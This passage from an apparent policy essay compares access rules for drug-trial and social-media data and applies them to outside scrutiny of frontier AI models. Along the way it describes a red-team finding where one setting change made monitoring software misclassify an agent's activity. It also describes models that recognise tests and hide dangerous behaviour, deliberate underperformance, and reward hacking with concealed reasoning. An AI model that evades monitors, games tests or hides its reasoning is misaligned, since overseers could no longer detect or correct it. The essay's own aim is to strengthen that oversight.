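Medicine has better checks for missing data. The FDAAA TrialsTracker uses the trial registry to list missing results. The Tamiflu reviewers knew which trials Roche had run, so they could pursue reports that the EMA lacked.

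Platform researchers usually have no such list. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), the platforms decide which formats, account types and historical records count as public data. Internal data are even harder to identify. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) worked out what data researchers would need from TikTok to study interference in Romania's election, but had to use the company's terms of service and other documents as evidence that the data existed. It recommends that platforms publish inventories of their data.

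*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* reports that some platforms have proposed having researchers submit hypotheses for the company to test instead. This would protect privacy, but researchers could not tell whether the company had used all the relevant data.

### What matters when a company resists

The EMA's 2010 policy change comes closest to an experiment on who should bear the burden of proof. The main difference was that the agency no longer treated reports on drugs as confidential by default, so a company had to justify withholding anything. The agency held the same kinds of documents before and after the change, under the same freedom of information law. Before it, two Danish researchers spent three years asking for reports on two drugs. In roughly the three years after it, the agency released more than 1.9 million pages on request, according to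 Drug Discovery News' *The pursuit of pharma data transparency*.

The FDA's history also shows that a regulator can hold trial data for decades without helping researchers. Drug companies have had to give the FDA their trial data since 1962, and the US has had a Freedom of Information Act since 1966. But in 1974 the FDA adopted regulations that keep nearly all company-submitted trial data from people who request it under the Act, and those rules were still in force when Morten and colleagues wrote. A bill to open the data failed in 1978, and industry lobbying weakened another attempt in 1984.

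Openness by default suits trial reports better than patient records. YODA and BioLINCC require researchers to justify their plans before they get access, which is reasonable when the data describe identifiable people. The DSA's vetted route also requires this justification.

The DSA also limits what people may use platform data to study. HIIG's *Why access rights to platform data for researchers restrict, not promote, academic freedom* (2024) argues that such laws define permitted research narrowly. A historian who isn't studying systemic risk has no claim to platform data under Article 40, whereas the EMA doesn't ask why somebody wants a trial report. This is a drawback, though a right to study systemic risks still gives researchers more than they had when platforms didn't have to give them any data.

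When a regulator already has the files, there is less need for penalties, because the company can't block access by doing nothing. The EMA has released reports without fining anyone. Similarly, since 2007 the FDA has had to publish an "approval package", with its own analysis and summaries of the supporting trials, within 30 days of approving a new kind of drug. In 2014 researchers used one of these packages to show that the lung drug roflumilast helped patients with severe disease but not those with milder disease.

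A company that still holds the data needs a reason to hand them over, and a letter from the regulator is sometimes enough. Morten and colleagues report that when the FDA sent a few dozen preliminary letters about missing trial results, more than 90% of recipients supplied the results, typically within weeks. They also estimate that reporting rose from about 60–65% in 2020 to 75–80% in late 2023, after the FDA had threatened fines and issued its first formal notices.

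Neither figure proves that letters and threats are enough, because the FDA chose who got the letters and some old trials may simply have reported late. In 2026, results were still missing for 29.6% of the relevant trials, by the FDA's own count. No penalty will recover all of these results, because some of the original sponsors no longer exist, according to the FDA Law Blog.

The platform cases give mixed evidence on fines as well. X promised to provide free access and end its ban on scraping only after the Commission fined it. But Scott and Seiling credit the Commission's investigation of the online marketplace AliExpress with setting a useful baseline for researcher access, and that was before the Commission had fined anyone under the DSA. Companies probably respond to the penalties they expect, and they are less likely to expect them from a regulator that never imposes any.

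Appeals decided most of the cases where somebody refused access. The Ombudsman changed the EMA's policy, a Canadian court removed the confidentiality agreement Health Canada had demanded from Peter Doshi, and the Berlin judges gave researchers a right they could enforce themselves. Companies can appeal too. After AbbVie and InterMune sued, an EMA spokesman told Drug Discovery News that the agency could no longer provide documents as it had before. PTC and MSD lost their cases but kept their reports closed for more than four years. An appeal helps researchers most if they can bring one themselves and the company can't keep everything closed while its own case is pending.

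### Deadlines, money and staff

Fixed deadlines seem to help only a little by themselves. Most of the American trials due by September 2019 missed theirs, and the time limit on Europe's coordinators hadn't produced any approvals by September 2026. Researchers who asked drug companies for patient-level data typically got it in about four months, with no legal deadline. Deadlines are still worth having, if only so that researchers know when they can complain.

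Money and skilled staff matter more as the material gets harder to use. The National Library of Medicine checks submissions to ClinicalTrials.gov, runs a helpline for sponsors and publishes guides for researchers, while NIH grants support some of the people who use the data. Because these records are so tidy, three researchers could use software to audit more than 4,000 trials. Patient files are harder to use. Reading a third of the patient files from Study 329 took about a thousand hours, and some YODA teams gave up because they lacked the statistical skills to use its platform.

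Enforcement also needs money. Congress gave the FDA and NIH new duties in 2007 without new funding, which Morten and colleagues consider a major reason for the weak enforcement. They add that splitting the job between two agencies let each blame the other.

Europe risks repeating the mistake. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes a circular problem in which researchers need data to win grants but need a grant to get through the application for data. Seiling and colleagues want more funding for researchers and coordinators, and suggest that researchers pool their resources and build shared systems for handling large amounts of data. Dedicated funding seems optional for access to summary results, but without it a right to platform logs may be of little use.

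### Six cases and nine rules

This comparison can't isolate the effect of any one rule. Nine rules, each present or absent, allow 512 combinations, and there are only six cases. Governments also adopt several rules at once. The EMA's requesters got a public gatekeeper, a demanding test for secrecy and a right of appeal under the same law, so nobody can tell how the agency would have behaved with only two of the three. The distinction between necessary and helpful rules is therefore a judgement based on how each case unfolded.

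Famous reanalyses are also a poor measure of success. People remember those of Tamiflu and Study 329 because the results embarrassed a company. Morten and colleagues report that outside researchers who examined the FDA's published files on COVID-19 vaccines largely confirmed that the vaccines were safe and effective. This was at least as useful to the public, but it is less likely to be listed among the achievements of access. The figures here also don't measure any gain in how honestly companies describe their trials.

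Trial datasets are much smaller and more standardised than platform data, and trial patients have gone through a careful consent process. Access rules cannot remove these differences, and some rules may have worked in medicine because the data were easier to share.

The DSA's vetted route is also too new to judge. The American law on trial results went more than nine years without detailed regulations, so judging it after its first year would have been premature.

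### Scandals, lawsuits and leaks

A sceptic could conclude from the same history that formal schemes deserve little of the credit. Scandals came before the most important American laws. Birth defects caused by thalidomide led Congress in 1962 to make companies give the FDA their trial data. Scandals over paroxetine and the painkiller Vioxx did much to bring about the 2007 law, after earlier attempts to open trial data had failed.

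The sceptic's best case is Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks and strokes. Independent researchers first got the relevant trial data years later, through litigation. They found warning signs in data that Merck and the FDA had held for nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. Morten and colleagues think earlier access could have prevented at least 39,000 deaths. That estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that regulators and doctors would have acted promptly on an outsider's warning, but even a small fraction of it would be many lives.

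Lawsuits have also exposed material that companies had not disclosed. *Transparency of Regulatory Data across the European Medicines Agency, Health Canada* (2021) names gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, alongside Vioxx as a case in which secrecy hid important information. Researchers compared internal company documents on ten gabapentin trials with the published versions. Science News reported that the numbers of participants didn't match in three of the trials, and that one article left out data from 40% of the participants. The UCSF Industry Documents Library describes an archive of millions of documents from the industries behind the opioid crisis, and legal settlements continue to add to the archive.

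Evidence from social media platforms also gives this view some support. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research that no access programme had offered to academics. Even the full decision with the figures on X's 143 applications became public through a hostile US congressional committee, which had subpoenaed it.

But scandals don't reliably give researchers access to data. After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook restricted what researchers could collect. Lawsuits over harm are slow, and they usually start only after many people have been hurt. Companies that settle often insist on getting their documents back. Lawyers also look for evidence that will win a case, which may not be what a researcher needs.

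Formal schemes cover far more routine cases than lawsuits do. By 2022 ClinicalTrials.gov held results for about 25,000 trials that had never appeared in a journal, according to a former director quoted by Morten and colleagues. Hardly any of those trials would ever have led to a lawsuit. Researchers who went to court for access in Canada and Berlin won because a law already governed the data they wanted.

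Scandal is probably a better explanation for why legislatures acted than any feature of the laws. Litigation and leaks also remain the main way for outsiders to read a company's emails and internal arguments, which none of the six schemes routinely makes available. But researchers have had to depend on formal access for evidence that doctors or voters need before a harm becomes a scandal.

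## Applying these rules to frontier models and their code

Most of the rules that gave researchers usable access to trial reports and platform data make sense for frontier AI too. AI companies have the same reasons as drug companies to prefer friendly researchers, soften the researchers' findings or leave out awkward records. Openness by default fits worst. The EMA can post a trial report online for anyone to download, but posting a closed model's weights would give away the whole product, which might also be dangerous.

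### What is different about AI

A rival that gets hold of a clinical study report learns how another company ran a trial, but a thief who gets a model's weights has a working copy of the model and can remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall stolen weights or leaked patient records. Leaked records mostly harm the patients themselves, whereas a stolen model could help someone attack people who have never used it. This danger exists even without outside researchers. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

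Training data and training methods need different protection. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls training data a "diffuse" secret because it is valuable only in bulk. A company can protect it by limiting how much of it leaves the company's computers. The design of a training algorithm is a "concentrated" secret that may fit in a few sentences, and no computer system can stop a visitor from remembering it.

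Some findings are also dangerous to publish. The Tamiflu reviewers could post 150,000 pages online, but a researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent shouldn't publish her prompts. The tests may need to stay secret too, because a developer who sees the questions might train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares the problem to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI researcher might therefore have to deposit her plan with the gatekeeper in confidence, rather than register it publicly as medical researchers do before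 a trial.

AI systems also change much faster than drugs. A company can alter a model's tools, filters or instructions without changing the model itself, so Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Deadlines therefore matter more for AI than for medicine, where they seem to have helped only a little.

The EMA routinely receives the full file on a drug, but no AI regulator routinely receives one on a model, so penalties for refusing access matter more in AI. Outsiders also have no register of training runs to check a company's records against. Brundage and colleagues suggest "compute accounting", or tracking what a company's chips were doing, so that a large unexplained gap might point to an undisclosed training run. They consider this technically hard to do well.

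Finally, a drug company needs permission before it tests a new drug on people, while an AI company can use a new model to work on its own systems long before release. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found, which no test of the model alone would have revealed. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored.

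### Three levels of access to a model

A gatekeeper can grant access that falls between a public chatbot and a copy of the weights. In a January 2026 paper on tests for dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | What the researcher gets | What she can detect | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
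| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and reasoning text; checkpoints; a version that doesn't refuse; the option to turn off safety filters; basic facts about training and safeguards | Obvious dangerous abilities; basic failures of the safeguards; whether a model can't answer or won't | Backdoors (hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour); abilities that few prompts bring out |
| AL2, grey-box | Retraining on her own data; the probability of each word in an answer; the safety filters' responses; the company's test methods | Abilities that safety training had hidden; rare behaviour; specific holes in the safeguards | Behaviour that shows up only in the model's full internal calculations |
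| AL3, white-box | The model's internal calculations; freedom to change how it learns; full internal test reports; a detailed breakdown of the training data | Deliberate underperformance on tests; misleading claims about the company's own tests | Problems outside the model, such as poor monitoring of internal use |

The second level, AL2, is useful because it shows researchers the model's word probabilities. Suppose a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in every 1,000 attempts. With AL1 access, a researcher would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that answer even once, whereas with AL2 she could read the 0.1% probability from a single reply. Word probabilities are less useful for long answers, because a model can express the same dangerous idea in many ways.

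The third level matters most if models behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) wants white-box access because a deceptive model that can recognize tests could look harmless in every one. The evidence that such access helps comes mainly from open models, whose weights anyone can download. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access, though Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI now covers model internals.

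Deeper access also reveals more about the model. A skilled user can work out some of a model's design from its word probabilities, and might recover part of the weights from its internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" with existing safeguards. That seems right for a few vetted teams, since companies have offered most of AL2's parts separately. Their confidence about AL3 calls for more caution, because it relies on privacy tools that still need to become more efficient.

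The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum that satisfies this, with at least 20 business days for most tests. They designed the three levels for evaluating models, and none includes training code. A researcher who wants to know how a company made its model therefore needs more access than AL3 provides.

### Inspecting a model without taking a copy

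The simplest method is for the developer to keep the model on its own servers and let researchers use it through a programming interface. This protects the weights fairly well, even when researchers can retrain the model or look at some of its internals. But the developer can see every question. It may promise not to keep a record, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have no clear way to verify this.

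Alternatively, the researcher can work at the company on its machines. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office. They can't take copies, and somebody logs every inspection. Charnock and colleagues argue in their paper on embedded assessments that on-site work can be safer than remote access, because the company doesn't have to send passwords and sensitive data over the internet to an evaluator whose security may be weak.

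That works well against hackers but poorly against the risk that a researcher will remember a training method and take it to a rival. The usual remedies are a confidentiality agreement and a cooling-off period before she can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators under strong restrictions might leak less than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. But an evaluator may visit several competitors in the same year, and a cooling-off rule would be hard on a doctoral student who needs a job.

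Neither method hides the researcher's test from the company. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, which exists when the evaluator and the model's owner each need some information that the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator may need to see the model's internals, while the owner may need to watch her secret test to check that she is staying within agreed limits.

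A secure enclave, which is a protected area in a computer chip, offers a way around this. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe a test that works roughly like this:

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave and loads software that both sides can inspect.
2. The chip produces a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that comes from the manufacturer. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to.
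3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. Either side can hide parts of its code, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. Both sides approve the code. The computer runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, took part in an early trial. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains that they used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets. The test took under two hours. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first test with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions never before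 used with any model. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its private questions.

The pilot was an advance, but its protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that AVERI could check, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google also ran the service that verified the chip's signature. An enclave protects its users if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them, and in this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model. An independent cloud provider would make the guarantee more convincing.

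The pilot used a fairly small model on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues say the extra computing is no longer the main obstacle, since enclaves add less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review take more effort. Enclaves work best when the researcher knows exactly what she wants to measure, and are a poor fit when she needs to read thousands of training records to find out what went wrong. A successful test also doesn't by itself show that the company loaded the same model it sells.

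A company can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. The two auditing schemes of this kind that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed assume that the company sees the whole audit, so they keep the model confidential but not the test.

Keeping test methods secret from a company can also limit what the test finds. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it could have helped the group that became METR find more in a test if it had known the group's methods. A researcher could reduce this problem by asking the company for advice on a practice version of her test and keeping the real questions private.

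### A request for one training run

An academic might want to know whether a model learned during training to produce whatever its grader rewarded, and whether the developer then fixed the problem or only hid it. She would ask for 20 checkpoints, the training code and the evaluation logs from one training run. No law entitles her to them today, so this example assumes that a country has created a public gatekeeper with powers like those of Europe's Digital Services Coordinators.

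The researcher first needs to know what exists, so the gatekeeper makes every developer keep a list of its large training runs, saved checkpoints and internal tests. In her application, she then has to show that she needs each item she requests. The checkpoints are easy to justify because she wants to know when the behaviour she is studying began. The full training code is harder to justify, so the gatekeeper might approve only the parts that reward the model and filter its training examples.

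The developer can object, but has to explain how sharing each item would cause harm and propose another way to provide access to it. It would probably point out that even a small amount of reward code can reveal a lot about its training method. Apollo and other supporters of access reply that financial auditors and chip factories already handle secrets from competing companies. The comparison with auditors is weak, because a rival can't do much with another company's accounts but could copy its training method. Chip factories are a better comparison, though they would lose enormous amounts of business if they leaked a client's design, and an academic has much less to lose. A more persuasive answer is to ask for less, as Apollo does when it suggests starting with an old training run, whose methods the developer may have already replaced.

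The researcher queries the checkpoints through an interface on the developer's servers. At each checkpoint, she collects 500 samples of the model's reasoning and counts how many mention pleasing the grader. Suppose the count is about 10 (2%) at each of the first 11 checkpoints and 40 (8%) at the twelfth. That jump is far larger than chance would normally produce with samples of this size.

She can now narrow her request for logs to the period between the eleventh and twelfth checkpoints, which is about a twentieth of the run if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. Apollo also suggests narrowing requests this way, which protects most of the developer's data. She reads the logs and the approved code on a secured computer at the developer's office. She also checks a random sample from the rest of the run for the same problem.

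She also needs the developer's record of what its staff noticed and how they responded. If they repeatedly saw suspicious reasoning and trained the model on nicer-looking examples, they may have taught it to hide the reasoning, and the final model's clean record would then be very weak evidence that such reasoning had stopped.

Companies may object that all this takes too much staff time and delays releases. Apollo answers the objection about delays well, because researchers can examine checkpoints while training continues. The objection about staff time is stronger, since someone has to prepare the logs and explain the code. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contracts and one staff member to coordinate the visit, which would save some negotiation but not much engineering time.

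The researcher sends her draft to the gatekeeper and the developer at the same time. The developer has 15 days to propose redactions and justify each one, and the gatekeeper decides which to accept.

| Passage in the draft | Likely objection | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| The share of grader-pleasing reasoning at each checkpoint | It will mislead the public | Publish it, with a reply from the developer |
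| The exact reward formula behind the jump | Trade secret | Describe the flaw in general terms and remove the formula |
| Prompts that made an early checkpoint give dangerous instructions | Public safety | Remove the prompts and share them with the developer and a government safety institute |
| When staff noticed the problem and what they did | Embarrassing and outside the study | Publish it without employees' names |

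The published report marks each redaction and indicates whether it affects the conclusion. If a reader doubts the result, a second team can apply to examine the same checkpoints, which the developer must keep for a fixed period. The gatekeeper reviews the reasons for hiding evidence, so someone other than the developer and the researcher has judged them, though the evidence itself stays private.

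Under the DSA's limits, the application alone would take 16 weeks, or about 33 if the developer used every chance to object. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. If the academic had applied the day Opus 4 came out, she would have had an answer on 11 September at the earliest, after Opus 4.1 had replaced it. If the developer had used every objection, she would have waited until 8 January, over six weeks after the release of Opus 4.5. The tests and the redaction review would then have taken at least another month.

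Researchers could still learn from her study how this kind of behaviour develops, but it would come too late to affect the model's release. If a gatekeeper vetted the researcher and her university's security in advance, it could decide each request in two or three weeks, because it would only have to consider the research question and the data. The DSA's procedure combines the vetting with the assessment of the request and repeats both for every project.

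### Who would run the system

Brundage and colleues want private auditors to check AI companies and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee them. They model the nonprofit on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by how much confidence the public can place in them. The AALs cover the whole company, unlike the three access levels, which mainly cover a model.

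| | What the auditors do | What they can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months | Glaring safety failures | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spend months on systems, documents and interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitor all major activities for years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
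| AAL-4 | Verify hardware, records and sites continuously | Deliberate, sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |

The estimates are very uncertain, and in January Brundage and colleagues thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. But cost is a weak objection to the lower levels, because annual AAL-2 audits of five companies might cost about $5 million in total.

A more serious objection is that auditors could become too close to the companies that pay them, as Enron's auditor did. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods, financial disclosure and limits on shopping for a friendly auditor. But they require payment from someone other than the company only at AAL-3, so independent payment is optional at the levels auditors can reach soon. Requiring companies to pay into a common fund for audits would fix the problem sooner. Auditing also gives no access to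 an academic with her own research question.

Charnock and colleagues favour placing evaluators inside the company permanently, with the same access as senior staff who do similar work. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and take serious unresolved problems to the company's board, and eventually to the government. This design suits the risks of internal use better than any other, because the evaluators would already be there when the company began using a new model. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate the cost. If each evaluator cost $300,000 a year, a team of six would cost each company $1.8 million a year.

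Voluntary embedding puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage. Embedded evaluators may find something embarrassing or create documents that a court can demand, as a court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. A company that admits nobody avoids both risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before publication. That would reassure companies, but as in METR's four-company exercise, a company could leave without the public finding out. Requiring every large developer to take part would remove the disadvantage without hiding any results.

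Embedded evaluators also can't investigate every question outsiders might have. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter describes embedded evaluations as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

The academic in the example therefore needs a public vetting body. It would review proposals, order developers to provide the data, settle disputes over redactions and pay for approved projects. If each project cost as much as an AAL-1 audit, 30 projects a year would cost $9 million to $18 million, plus the cost of the body's staff. The body should leave checkpoints and code on the developers' computers, because a central store of several companies' secrets would be an obvious target for spies.

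Such a body could also stall, as Europe's vetted route did in its first ten months, or give in to political pressure, also a risk with the proposed American law on platform data. A fixed budget and a right to challenge refusals in court would reduce that danger but not remove it.

The body would also have to find people who understand frontier training and don't work for the companies. The Frontier Model Forum calls the field of outside assessors "relatively nascent". When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to produce more evaluators over time. That is plausible, but in the first few years new assessments would mostly draw staff away from existing ones. Apollo makes the better point that one specialist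 group can use the same skills at several companies.

A new vetting body could begin with a few requests about old training runs. These would carry less risk for developers, and the staff could learn to judge trade-secret claims before they had to decide one about a model still in training.
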